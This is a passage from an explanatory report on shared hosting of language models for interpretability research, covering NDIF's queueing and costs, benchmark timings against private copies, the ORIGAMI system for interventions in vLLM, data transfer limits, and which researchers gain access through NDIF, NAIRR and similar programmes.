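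The simplest way for the host to shorten the wait for most users is to let short jobs go first. In the 70% example, this reduces the average wait for a short job only from about 140 seconds to 97, because many short jobs still arrive during a ten-minute job that the host cannot interrupt.

Time limits deal with this more directly. If users have to split long jobs into pieces of at most one minute, and short jobs still go first, a short job waits about 11 seconds on average. But long jobs take longer to finish because other jobs run between the pieces, and the labs running them need code that can stop and resume.

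The host could also give long jobs their own queue and their own copy. Short jobs would then wait only about 1.5 seconds, but the second copy would double the cost. The two copies would be busy an average of 35% of the time, which halves the largest possible saving from sevenfold to 3.5-fold. A host with five copies could avoid this loss. Long jobs make up a fifth of the work in this example, so the host could reserve one copy for them and keep all five busy 70% of the time.

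The lab with the patching experiment may not realise that it is delaying other labs. Its sweep of 1,900 runs, at 2.4 seconds each, would block a host without time limits for 76 minutes if the lab sent it as a single session. If the lab sends each run as a separate job, other labs' jobs can run in between.

Argonne's shared inference service separates large jobs in much the same way. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté et al., 2025) reports that the service handled 8.7 million tasks in about ten months, of which 4.6 million arrived in just 49 batches. An average batch held about 94,000 tasks, which would have blocked a shared copy for hours. The service uses shared copies for interactive work but runs each batch as a separate job on the cluster, with a private copy of the model loaded only for that batch.

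### Usage at three shared services

Argonne, the University of Arizona and the German computing centre GWDG have published usage figures for services that keep models loaded for many researchers. These services are imperfect comparisons for a host like NDIF because none gives white-box access, but the figures show how much researchers use a shared model when they have one.

At Arizona, users needed very little of a server's time. *AI-VERDE* (Mithun, Noriega-Atala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78 users made 96,403 calls to the university's own models in the first six months and received 34.8 million tokens in reply. Argonne measured 1,677 tokens per second when it flooded an eight-GPU server running Llama 3.3 70B with requests. At that rate, one server could generate Arizona's six months of replies in less than six hours. Arizona's traffic was too light for such efficient batching, but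 even if a server had handled the calls one at a time, at six seconds each, it would have been busy for only about 160 hours, or less than 4% of the period.

This is far below the 70% in the cost model, but the service may still have saved money. The break-even point depends on how many hours the users would otherwise have rented, including idle time. Arizona's users belonged to five courses and ten research projects. If each of these 15 groups would have rented a similar server for 49 hours a month, one shared server costs less. A course that wants its chatbot available throughout the working week needs about 176 hours a month. Because utilisation was low, the service could have taken on many more users at almost no extra cost.

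Argonne's service was busier. Its 76 users generated over 10 billion tokens in the ten months. At the speeds Tanikanti and colleagues measured for Llama 3.3 70B, one server could generate that many in about 60 days, or around one fifth of the period. This is a rough estimate, because the service offers models from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters and those speeds came from servers under full load. Still, that is little use for a service that runs on a 24-server cluster and offers more than a dozen models. Argonne limits the waste by releasing a model's servers after two hours without a request.

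Offering many models makes high utilisation harder, because *N* includes only the labs that want the same model. Sixty labs that agree on Llama 3.1 405B would spend a third of what renting costs. If they split evenly between three models of that size, each model has 20 labs using it and the saving disappears. GWDG's users have asked for custom models that few others would want, and the centre is looking for ways to offer them without each one permanently occupying GPUs.

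Nights and weekends are another source of idle time. GWDG's service had 400 to 500 users on a typical working day in 2024, and *Chat AI* (Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues, 2024) reports that usage dropped at weekends and on holidays. Suppose a host is 70% busy for eight hours on each of 22 weekdays and idle otherwise. Its utilisation over the month is only 17%, so at *b* = 0.1 renting would cost at most 1.7 times as much.

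Doosthosseini and colleagues suggest freeing the GPUs at night for the cluster's ordinary jobs. A host that pays for only those 176 hours a month would break even with renting at five labs, and the sevenfold limit would apply again. This suits a host inside a larger cluster, where other jobs are waiting for the GPUs, but is less convenient for researchers in distant time zones.

Adding copies may also add less capacity than the model assumes. When Argonne went from one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to four, output rose only 2.9-fold. Tanikanti and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the software that passes requests to the copies. If a large host lost capacity at the same rate, its largest saving would fall from sevenfold to about fivefold.

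None of the three publications compares the costs of a shared service and private copies for the same work. The Argonne and GWDG papers give no costs. Mithun and colleagues claim a much lower cost than commercial alternatives, but their comparison table covers features such as privacy and group management, not prices. They say hardware for a large user base often costs more than $50,000 but give no breakdown. The break-even points above therefore rest on list prices and assumed working habits. A better test would be to run the same experiments both ways and compare the total costs, including the cost of people's time.

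### Loading time and staff

A lab that rents a server has to load the model at the start of each session. At GWDG, larger models took up to ten minutes to load, and the largest that the centre hosted itself had about 70 billion parameters, so Llama 3.1 405B could well take longer. At ten minutes per load, nine sessions a month use up an hour and a half of the lab's 36.5 hours, or about 4%. That is tolerable, but a researcher who needs only five minutes to check a result pays for fifteen. A shared host avoids this as long as the model stays loaded. If the host unloads idle models, as Argonne does, the first user after a quiet period must wait for the model to load and possibly for the cluster to free some GPUs.

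Staff costs are harder to estimate. The *AquiLLM* prices leave out storage, networking, engineering and maintenance. At GWDG, the model servers failed often, sometimes in ways the centre's software could not repair automatically, and adding a new model took manual work. A lab with a private copy faces many of the same failures and usually relies on a doctoral student rather than a system administrator to fix them.

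Staff time can move the break-even point in either direction. Suppose a host for one model needs one full-time engineer, at $15,000 a month including overheads. If private copies took no staff time, the shared copy would need 29 labs to break even with renting, up from the original 20. But labs that run their own copies each have to make the same repairs. If maintenance takes each lab one day a month, at $500 a day, the break-even point falls to 23 labs. At two days a month, it falls to 19.

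NDIF's budget gives a more pessimistic estimate. Its $9 million award covers four years, or about $187,500 a month. Suppose all of this went to running one copy of Llama 3.1 405B, with the server an additional cost at the AWS price. NDIF would then need about 100 labs to break even with renting, if each saved one day of maintenance a month. This overstates the cost of hosting, because the award also paid for developing NNsight and NDIF spreads its costs over several models. Even so, one copy could serve 100 labs at the assumed 70% load, if that many wanted to study the same model.

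## How fast is a shared host, and which experiments does it handle badly?

A shared host tends to be faster than a private copy for short experiments and slower for long ones. The lab doesn't have to load the model, but it has to send each run over a network. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured both effects with activation patching. Each run used a batch of 32 prompts from a standard dataset of sentences like the one about Mary and John. They timed a private copy on a machine with four H100 GPUs, then the same work through an NDIF server on the same type of hardware.

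Loading Llama 3.1 70B into GPU memory took 43.6 seconds, while reaching the copy that NDIF had already loaded took 0.7 seconds. After that, each run took 1.99 seconds on the private copy and 2.37 seconds through NDIF. If *S* is the set-up time and *r* the time per run, the two arrangements tie after *n* runs:

*n* = (*S* private − *S* host) / (*r* host − *r* private)

For Llama 3.1 70B this is 42.92 / 0.377, or about 114 runs. The table adds Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of OPT, an older family of models from Meta.

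| Model | Set-up, private / host | Each run, private / host | Runs until they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 1.24 s / 0.41 s | 0.07 s / 0.63 s | 1.5 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 s / 0.37 s | 0.43 s / 0.77 s | 16 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s / 0.42 s | 1.89 s / 2.74 s | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 s / 0.52 s | 0.33 s / 1.00 s | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s / 0.70 s | 1.99 s / 2.37 s | 114 |

These tie points are rough. OPT 66B ties at 27 runs and Llama 3.1 70B at 114, though the two models are almost the same size. Each tie point depends on a small difference between two run times, and the published error margins alone allow anything from about 85 to 175 runs for Llama 3.1 70B.

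NDIF was slower per run than a separate copy at every model size Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, by between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds, and its only advantage was faster set-up. Their tables therefore don't support their claim that remote execution improves runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more. If a lab loads a model for a single run and then stops, NDIF is already faster overall at 1.3 billion parameters (1.04 seconds in total, against 1.31).

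The difference in speed rarely matters much in practice. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so a full patching sweep over a 15-token prompt takes 1,200 runs. At the measured speeds, the sweep would take 41 minutes on a private copy, including loading the model, and 47 minutes through NDIF.

The lab could probably save most of those six minutes by sending its runs as a session. The extra time per run seems to come mainly from communication, and a session would add most of that time only once. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give this as a reason to use sessions but publish no timings for them. But on a host that runs requests one at a time, a session that long would hold up every other lab.

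### Waits that the benchmark left out

The 43.6 seconds cover only loading the weights into memory. Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, so the test machine loaded more than 3 GB per second, which requires fast storage with the weights already on it. If loading takes ten minutes, as at GWDG, the tie point rises from 114 runs to about 1,600, so the 1,200-run sweep finishes sooner on the host.

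A lab that uses a cluster also has to wait for GPUs. On the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, the median wait for several GPUs was about two days, and a private copy would need about 460,000 runs to make up that time. Researchers can do other work while they wait, but they can't test an idea on the day they have it.

The benchmark also left out waits on the host's side. It measured the delay from sending requests to NDIF, but with no queue. If every run waited an average of three seconds behind other labs' jobs, the shared host and a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B would take the same total time at 13 runs instead of 114. The 0.7-second set-up time applies only to a model that the host keeps loaded. NDIF listed Llama 3.1 405B as "warm" in June 2026, so the first user after a quiet period may well have to wait for it to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give no timings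 for a model of that size.

The software and hardware have also changed. The benchmark used NNsight's graph design, and NDIF (2025) announced a preliminary release of the more flexible version 0.5 in June 2025. The hosted models now run on H200 and A40 GPUs. An H200 reads its memory faster than an H100, and an A40 much more slowly, so run times today could be shorter or longer than the benchmark's.

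### A hundred users at once

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 users sharing a host that ran Llama 3.1 8B on a single 48 GB workstation GPU. Each request contained the word "hello" up to 24 times and saved the output of one randomly chosen layer. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and response times became more spread out.

If a server runs requests one by one, the longest wait should grow linearly with the number of requests that arrive together. If each request takes 0.2 seconds and 100 arrive together, the last user waits 20 seconds. Once the server is busy, adding users doesn't increase the number of requests it completes per second.

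Parallel co-tenancy could improve this considerably, because a GPU processing a short prompt spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it has to read them only once for a whole batch. The load test measured the system without parallel co-tenancy.

The test was also easy because all the requests were tiny, none changed the model's activations, and each returned less than 200 KB. Real users would mix such requests with long sessions, which lengthen everyone's wait, as queueing theory predicts.

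### Why interventions conflict with fast serving

NNsight is about as fast as other research tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with three other libraries, baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens, on the same private machine. A patching run on Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds with each. TransformerLens took over three times as long as NNsight to load the model, probably because it converts the weights to its own format. All four libraries are slow compared with a commercial-style serving program such as vLLM, which gets much of its speed from three techniques that make the model's internals hard to change.

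With continuous batching, the program assembles a new batch at every step, so prompts can join and leave while others are still in progress. It stores the tokens of all prompts in one long list, and their positions change from step to step, so code that intervenes on the last token of a particular prompt has to find that token again each time.

CUDA graphs cause a bigger problem. Running a model involves many small GPU operations, and the CPU normally starts each one separately. With a CUDA graph, the program records the whole sequence once, and the GPU replays it without waiting for the CPU. The recording fixes the size of every array and its address in memory. A researcher's Python code runs on the CPU, so the program can't execute it in the middle of a replay and has to go back to starting operations one at a time, which is called eager execution.

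FlashAttention discards attention scores after using them, so researchers who want to study the scores can't read them. In each attention layer, the model computes these scores to determine how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The full table of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so 16,000 tokens give 256 million entries for every attention head, and a layer has dozens of heads. FlashAttention avoids storing this table by computing the scores in small blocks in the GPU's fastest memory and using them immediately.

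*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that avoids much of this conflict by building interventions into vLLM before the recording starts. The researcher specifies a layer, a location within it, an operation and, if needed, a condition. A compiler turns these into GPU operations and inserts them into the sequence that vLLM records. While the model runs, a table with one bit for each request-intervention pair determines which tokens each intervention changes. The recording stays the same from batch to batch, and the program only has to update the table.

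Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to keep only the attention scores above a chosen threshold *τ*. The final scores for a token add up to 1, so at most 1/*τ* scores can exceed the threshold. With *τ* = 0.05, a token has at most 20 such scores, and a text of 16,000 tokens has at most 320,000 per head instead of 256 million. The GPU can discard low scores early because it divides each one by a running total that only grows, so a score below the threshold can never rise above it. On long texts, this method reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for computing the scores a second time.

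Blum and colleagues tested nine interpretability methods on four models with 8 billion to 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84%. They also compared ORIGAMI with two research libraries by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts the model's behaviour, to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Software | Added time between output tokens |
|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | 1.2% |
| NNsight | 154% |
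| TransformerLens | 443% |

NNsight takes about 2.5 times as long to generate a token as vLLM normally does, and TransformerLens takes about 5.4 times as long. The comparison favors vLLM because Blum and colleagues kept the server full of requests, which is when vLLM's techniques help most. They ran TransformerLens only once. The figures also describe text generation, whereas a patching run usually needs just one pass through the model, so a lab can't estimate its patching times by multiplying by 2.5.

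NNsight and TransformerLens cut throughput by at least 85%, both for steering and for reading activations, in one layer or all of them. The slowdown also affects a lab that runs NNsight on its own machine, because execution is eager there too, but a shared host loses more from it. A host that recovered that capacity could serve several times as many labs with the same GPUs, while a lab that spends most of its session thinking about the last result would mainly leave its GPUs idle for longer.

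However, ORIGAMI is not ready to replace NNsight on a public host. It doesn't strictly separate the memory of simultaneous interventions, so a faulty one could corrupt another lab's results. It also doesn't check whether researchers' own GPU code is safe to record. Blum and colleagues say production systems would need both safeguards, and a host open to hundreds of strangers needs them even more.

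ORIGAMI is also less flexible than NNsight. It offers a fixed set of locations in each layer and requires manual work for every new model architecture, while NNsight can reach any module in a PyTorch model. ORIGAMI's interventions must also be set up before the server starts. Switching an existing one on or off takes microseconds, but adding a new one presumably requires a restart, which took vLLM 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and a minute for a model with 32 billion parameters. That is acceptable for a company that monitors its chatbot with the same few probes for months. But on a shared host, dozens of researchers may each change their experiment every few minutes, and each restart would interrupt everyone. A shared host would therefore do best to use ORIGAMI for popular, standard operations and keep NNsight available for everything else.

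### Models split across several GPUs

Private copies have also become easier to run. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B on a single machine with four 48 GB workstation GPUs and recorded activations from all 80 layers while the model generated text. They used the recordings for the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activations into the model's final output step to show which word the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer.

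Desai and colleagues save one small vector per layer for each new token and convert all the vectors to words at the end. Their baseline instead ran the model again for each layer it examined. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method took 20 seconds for 500 tokens and the baseline took 833 seconds, so their method was about 41 times as fast. For a 1,500-token text from Llama 3.1 70B, the saved vectors take up about 2 GB per type of activation.

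The paper's numbers should be treated with caution. The caption of one results table still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results. A run of 1,500 tokens takes 75 seconds according to the text but 61.3 according to a table. The steering results include layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The 41-fold gain is measured against the authors' own reimplementation of an inefficient method. One pass could quite plausibly be faster than dozens, but other researchers should repeat the timings before a lab buys hardware because of them. Four such GPUs have 192 GB between them, enough for the 140 GB of weights, so the basic claim that a lab can study a 70-billion-parameter model this way is sound.

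### Moving activations over the network

Some experiments run quickly on a shared host but produce more data than the lab can easily download. Each activation vector between the layers of Llama 3.1 405B contains 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB at 16 bits. The download times below assume 60 MB per second, the speed of the network Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used to compare NDIF with Petals.

| Saved from a million tokens of text | Size | Download time |
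|---|---|---|
| Every token, all 126 layers | 4.1 TB | 19 hours |
| Every token, one layer | 33 GB | 9 minutes |
| Last token of each 1,000-token text, one layer | 33 MB | 0.5 seconds |
| Average vector of one layer | 33 KB | Under a millisecond |

As with its patching scores, the lab can often avoid the large downloads by doing the next step on the server. To compute an average, the experiment can keep a running total and return a single vector. The lab can also train a linear probe on the server. This is a simple classifier that tests whether, say, a sentence's truth can be read from the activations. A yes/no probe for this model has 16,384 weights plus one constant, so the lab downloads 33 KB instead of 33 GB.

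Sample code from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues trains a more ambitious probe on Llama 3.1 405B, which predicts the second layer's output from the first layer's. The code wouldn't run as written because it sets the vectors' width to 4,096, which is correct for the 8B model but not for the 405B. With the right width, the probe would have about 268 million weights. Downloading them at 16 bits each would take nine seconds, compared with 18 minutes for the activations from both layers.

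This approach requires the lab to know in advance what it wants to compute, which it often doesn't in exploratory work. A researcher who saved only the average has to run the million tokens again to test a new idea, when saved activations would have let them test it without using the model. Saving all the activations is much easier on a private copy with fast local storage.

### Experiments that suit a private copy

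Five kinds of work fit a shared host badly. NDIF's on-demand loading removes only some of the obstacles.

| Experiment | Main obstacle on a shared host | Does on-demand loading help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Days of GPU time and a lot of extra memory | No |
| Full fine-tuning | It changes the weights that others are using | Only for studying the result |
| Long sweeps | Delay on every run, or blocking other users | No |
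| Altered architectures | The host has no matching model | Sometimes |
| Unhosted models and checkpoints | The weights are not in memory | Yes, if they fit |

Training a sparse autoencoder is the clearest example of an experiment that a shared host handles badly, because it needs so much memory. For Llama 3.1 405B, an autoencoder with eight features for each number in the activation vector would have 4.3 billion weights. Training it with Adam, the usual optimisation method, takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 69 GB in total. NDIF's large server has around 320 GB left after loading the model, so one lab would take up about a fifth of the memory that all users share.

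Researchers also often train on a billion tokens or more, and downloading that many activation vectors from one layer would take over six days. The lab could train on the server instead, but running a billion tokens through the full model would keep eight H200 GPUs busy for about three days, even at 40% of their peak speed. A host that takes requests in turn could not allow this during normal service.

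Using a finished autoencoder is more practical. Blum and colleagues found that reading features from one layer added 2.6% to 9.1% to the time between tokens, depending on the model, and reading from five layers added 13.5% to 42.8%. Part of the slowdown came from memory use. Five autoencoders for Llama 3.1 70B took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, which left less room for users' requests. A host could reasonably keep a few popular autoencoders loaded and share them along with the model.

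Full fine-tuning, which needs a private copy anyway, has the same memory problem on a larger scale. At 16 bytes per weight, retraining Llama 3.1 70B takes 1,120 GB, nearly all the memory of NDIF's largest server. If the lab then publishes the new weights, it could ask NDIF to load them, then study the retrained model there.

A shared host handles some changes to a model's architecture better than others. A lab can switch off an attention head or replace a layer's output with its own calculation through an ordinary intervention, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list custom attention mechanisms among the changes NNsight supports. But the server may still compute the original layer before the lab's code overwrites its output, so the lab can't measure how much time a leaner design would save. A model with a new structure needs its own trained weights, and the host must be willing to run its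 code.

### How far on-demand loading helps

When NDIF sought volunteers for its "hot-swapping" pilot in September 2025, it said a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face. By April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertised on-demand deployment of models, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. The same page shows hosted models that include the language model gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. The available models change over time, and NDIF's *Get Started* refers users to a status page for the current list.

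NDIF can load a model on demand only if it fits in the available memory. Each of NDIF's A40 servers has 192 GB, enough for Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits. A model that needs more has to go on the single H200 server, unless NDIF splits it over several smaller servers. If one lab requests DeepSeek R1 while another is using Llama 3.1 405B on the H200 server, one of them has to wait. On-demand loading therefore adds the most choice for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which many labs could load themselves. It still helps researchers who have no GPUs or who need an unusual model for only an afternoon.

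Swapping also removes the host's speed advantage. The 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B would take about four minutes to load at the rate in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' benchmark, and nearly an hour at GWDG's slowest rate. A private copy takes just as long to load on the same hardware, so the host no longer saves set-up time, and the private copy is faster overall from the first run.

Loading time matters most in research on checkpoints, because the lab has to load a different set of weights for each measurement. Suppose a lab tests 20 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model, with a few patching runs each, to find out when the model learned to keep track of names. Loading all 20 would take about 15 minutes at the benchmark's speed, or more than three hours if each took ten minutes, whether the lab used a shared host or its own copy. A shared host would still save the lab the cost of renting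 GPUs that do little except load weights.

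## Who gains access when models are hosted centrally, and who does not?

Labs can choose between shared hosting and a private copy based on speed and cost only if they could use either. Many academic labs could not load a private copy of Llama 3.1 405B, because they have neither the GPUs nor the money to rent them. A shared host may be their only way to study a model of that size. But a free service doesn't automatically reach the people with the fewest alternatives. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that about 71% of the researchers who used US national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 worked at R1 universities, the top research category in the US, and that they used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

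Those two shares imply that an average R1 user received only about a fifth more time than a user from elsewhere, so most of the gap came from R1 universities having more of the users. It is hard to say how unfair this was, because R1 universities also employ many of the people who need a supercomputer, and Allen and Taufer don't give the R1 share of potential users. They mainly call for better evidence, and acknowledge that little systematic data exists on regional and undergraduate institutions.

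Computing research budgets differ widely even among R1 universities. Allen and Taufer compared them at 146 of these universities for the 2024 financial year. The median was $6.1 million in states covered by EPSCoR, an NSF programme for states that win little federal research money, and $14.9 million in other states.

### How many GPUs researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, for a few days per experiment. Allen and Taufer still relied on this figure in November 2026. The most common cards had 24, 48 or 80 GB of memory, so four of them hold between 96 and 320 GB. Four 48 GB cards can hold Llama 3.1 70B, but even four 80 GB cards fall far short of the 810 GB that Llama 3.1 405B needs at 16 bits. Combining servers was not an option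 for the 41% of respondents who said their institution's cluster could not run one job across more than one machine.

The survey also found that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. A shared copy of Llama 3.1 405B may need 20 labs before it costs less than renting, but a lab that can't afford to rent must either use the shared copy or forgo the experiment.

Fifty volunteers are weak evidence about academia as a whole. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited them by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. About 60% were doctoral students, who may not know what their institution would give them if they asked. Even in a random sample of 50, a figure of 41% could be off by 14 percentage points either way.

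A larger and older survey found that the typical researcher had about as little compute, while a few people had far more. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 language researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics, for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Of these, 229 estimated how many GPUs they could use, for a total of about 11,200. Fifteen people had 85.6% of those GPUs, while 87.8% of the 229 had only 9.7%, an average of about five each.

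The second figure depends heavily on the best-equipped respondent, who reported 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of the total. Without that answer, the share available to the 87.8% would rise from 9.7% to about 13%. The survey also asked about GPUs "available" to a researcher, so two colleagues with access to the same cluster could both have counted it. Neither problem affects another finding, that 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked computing resources. The survey may well understate the problem worldwide, since nobody from Africa responded.

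The divide is only partly between universities and companies. Lee and colleagues found that researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than academics, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer gap in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with an industry author reported hardware on average five times as powerful as that of other teams. Both results can be right, because a few companies with enormous clusters raise the average without giving the typical industry researcher much more hardware. Some industry teams had much the same resources as academics.

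Besiroglu and colleagues also found that academic labs produced about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. Universities have largely moved from building the largest models to studying those that companies release. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that research on interpretability, safety and security get priority for publicly funded computing, because they expect companies to neglect it.

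### Do labs study small models because they lack hardware?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that this shortage has shaped interpretability research. Most of the recent papers in their survey used models that score below 40% on MMLU. The team estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The survey's 184 papers came from a 2024 review of the field, so the sample reflects what that review's authors chose to cite.

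The survey doesn't record why researchers chose the models they did, but hardware limits can't be the whole reason. Yi-34B, which scores far above 40%, takes up 68 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU or across four of the 24 GB cards in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey. A typical academic could therefore have run a much more capable model than most of these papers used, at least from November 2023, when Yi-34B came out.

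Running a model once is easier than experimenting on it. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' benchmark, a patching run with NNsight took more than four times as long on Llama 3.1 8B as on GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 34 billion parameters would be slower still, and it would occupy GPUs that other students may be waiting for. A lab that can barely load a large model may therefore sensibly choose a smaller one.

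Researchers also choose small models because other researchers have used them. The standard collection of sentences like the one about Mary and John comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters. Anyone who wants to check or extend that study has good reason to use the same model, however many GPUs they own. A small model also has fewer parts, so a lab has a better chance of accounting for every part involved in a task.

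Google's language model BERT shows how strongly researchers can converge on one model. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. The study of BERT became known as "BERTology". A shared model makes results comparable and saves researchers from learning a new system. But BERT also took little compute to run, so we can't tell from its popularity whether researchers chose it for that reason or for the benefits of sharing a model.

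An experiment could test whether labs study small models because they lack the hardware for larger ones. If a host had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery. A year or two later, someone could compare the largest model studied in each group's papers. If the labs with access moved to larger models and the others did not, hardware would be a large part of the explanation. If both groups stayed with small models, convenience and scientific habit would matter more. NDIF had a similar opportunity in autumn 2025, when researchers had to apply to its hot-swapping pilot.

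The evidence for the gap is now dated. *NDIF*, the NDIF team's 2026 poster for neuroscientists, still used the 184 papers to report a 40% difference in MMLU performance between commonly studied models and the leading ones. Those papers come from a review published in the year NDIF's grant began, so they can only describe the field before hosting had much chance to change it.

### Has hosting changed who does the research?

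By June 2026, NDIF counted more than 110 published papers that used "NDIF and NNsight". This count doesn't separate hosted experiments from those that labs ran with NNsight on their own GPUs. Papers based on private copies are evidence that the library is useful, but not that a shared host gave anyone access.

A narrower list in April 2026 had 32 papers under "Research Using NDIF". If all 32 used hosted models and were among the 110, hosted work would make up 29% of the total. But NDIF counts the NNsight library as one of its three parts, so the experiments in some of the 32 may have run entirely on private hardware.

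NDIF also has an automated catalogue that includes papers "citing or using NDIF/NNsight". Blum and colleagues' ORIGAMI paper would qualify because it compares its system with NNsight, although the comparison does not cover access to hosted models.

NDIF claims more than 100 universities and labs but doesn't say how many of them sent experiments to the host or what other hardware they had. The count therefore doesn't show whether hosting brought new people into the field, such as researchers at small colleges, or mainly saved some engineering for researchers whose institutions already had large clusters.

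NDIF processes every remote request, so it could answer much of this question by publishing the number of active users and the GPU time for each model, grouped by type of institution. It could do this without revealing anyone's experiments. Asking users at registration what the largest model they can run without NDIF is would also show how much of the hosted work depends on NDIF.

Some researchers have used NDIF's tools to study subjects such as how models represent concepts in several languages and process sentences. It is unknown how many of these researchers could not have done their work without them.

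### Who can use NDIF?

In its FAQ, NDIF limits the NSF-funded computing to "educational and research users with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator", who will create accounts through a service that checks their institutional login. But in its sign-up instructions, NDIF offers a free API key without mentioning this restriction and calls all its models "open for public use".

The FAQ most likely describes the intended rule, while the sign-up instructions describe current practice. The FAQ says the restriction "will" apply. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report on a national computing programme that supports NDIF, also describes NDIF as a service for US researchers. A lab in Nairobi or Berlin can probably register today, but planning a two-year project around NDIF would be risky without written confirmation or a US collaborator.

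The collaborator rule would help some foreign labs much more than others. A well-known group in Europe can usually find an American co-author. A lab with few international contacts may need the host more but be less likely to find one. Independent researchers, who do a fair amount of AI safety work, could also have trouble if access requires an institutional login. For a restricted model such as Llama, every user also needs the developer's permission.

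Once registered, researchers still have to write their own experiments. NNsight removes the work of splitting a model across GPUs, but users need to know Python and PyTorch and have some idea of what to look for inside a model. NDIF also offers Workbench, a web application for running experiments without code, which suits teaching and first attempts. With PIT-UN, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, NDIF runs a training programme. The training probably helps newcomers more than another GPU would, because they need to be able to form a testable question about a model before free access to it is of much use.

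Central hosting favours labs with slow internet connections, provided they know how to keep the large intermediate results on the server. At 10 megabits per second, a lab would need about seven and a half days to download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B to its own machine. If it used a host instead, it would need about an hour and a half to download the 7 GB of output scores from its 1,900 patching runs, and almost no time to download only the 1,900 gaps between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

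The benefit of central hosting depends on a lab's hardware and the models the host offers. A student with only a laptop benefits even from a hosted copy of Llama 3.1 8B. A lab with four 48 GB GPUs can run that model itself and gains most from the 405B version. A lab that studies a model NDIF hasn't loaded gains nothing until NDIF agrees to load it. Nobody gains access to the internals of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, a gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation of their system. They argue that developers could offer the same kind of access without releasing weights, but developers would have to choose to do so.

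### Applying for computing time

A lab that can't pay for a private copy can apply for time on public machines. In the US, the main programme for AI research is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which has run as a pilot since 2024 and combines computing from government agencies and companies. Applicants must be based in the US, reviewers judge the merit of each proposal, and successful projects receive 12 months of access, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

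The pilot has grown quickly. It began with 35 projects, 27 on NSF-funded systems and eight on Department of Energy systems, as FedScoop reported in *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. NSF counted over 400 research teams by September 2025 and over 600 after two years. Allen and Taufer put the total at about 900 after two and a half years, but they include educators as well as research teams.

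These totals count awards but not rejected applications, so they don't show how hard it is to get access. Demand seems to have been heavy. NAIRR planned to decide by the end of each month on requests submitted by the 15th, but at one point in 2024 it received so many that it told applicants in the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* to expect a decision within three months. In that time, a lab could register with NDIF and test an idea on Llama 3.1 70B.

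NAIRR has an advantage for labs that need a lot of computing, because they can load any model and run it for days. But labs also need the skills to use the GPUs they are allocated. In June 2025, NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) extra money to assign a staff expert to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine. This suggests that even teams whose proposals had passed review needed help using the hardware well.

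NDIF uses computing from NAIRR, so the choice between them is partly a choice about how to allocate the same public resource. A server can run short experiments for dozens of labs through NDIF, or one project could use it to train a sparse autoencoder. NSF will soon have to make such choices for the long term. In September 2026 it established an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the NAIRR pilot into a permanent service.

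The UK has also offered researchers time on its Isambard-AI supercomputer through competitive calls. One call for short projects was open only to UK-based groups in universities and public research organisations. It covered fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security, so an interpretability lab would have had to apply under the first of these. An independent panel of AI researchers considered whether the work would be impossible without Isambard-AI. But it also considered applicants' previous use of GPUs, which favours those who already had access to them.

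### How to share a busy host

A host with spare capacity can accept everyone. When labs request more time than the host has, its allocation rule determines which labs miss out.

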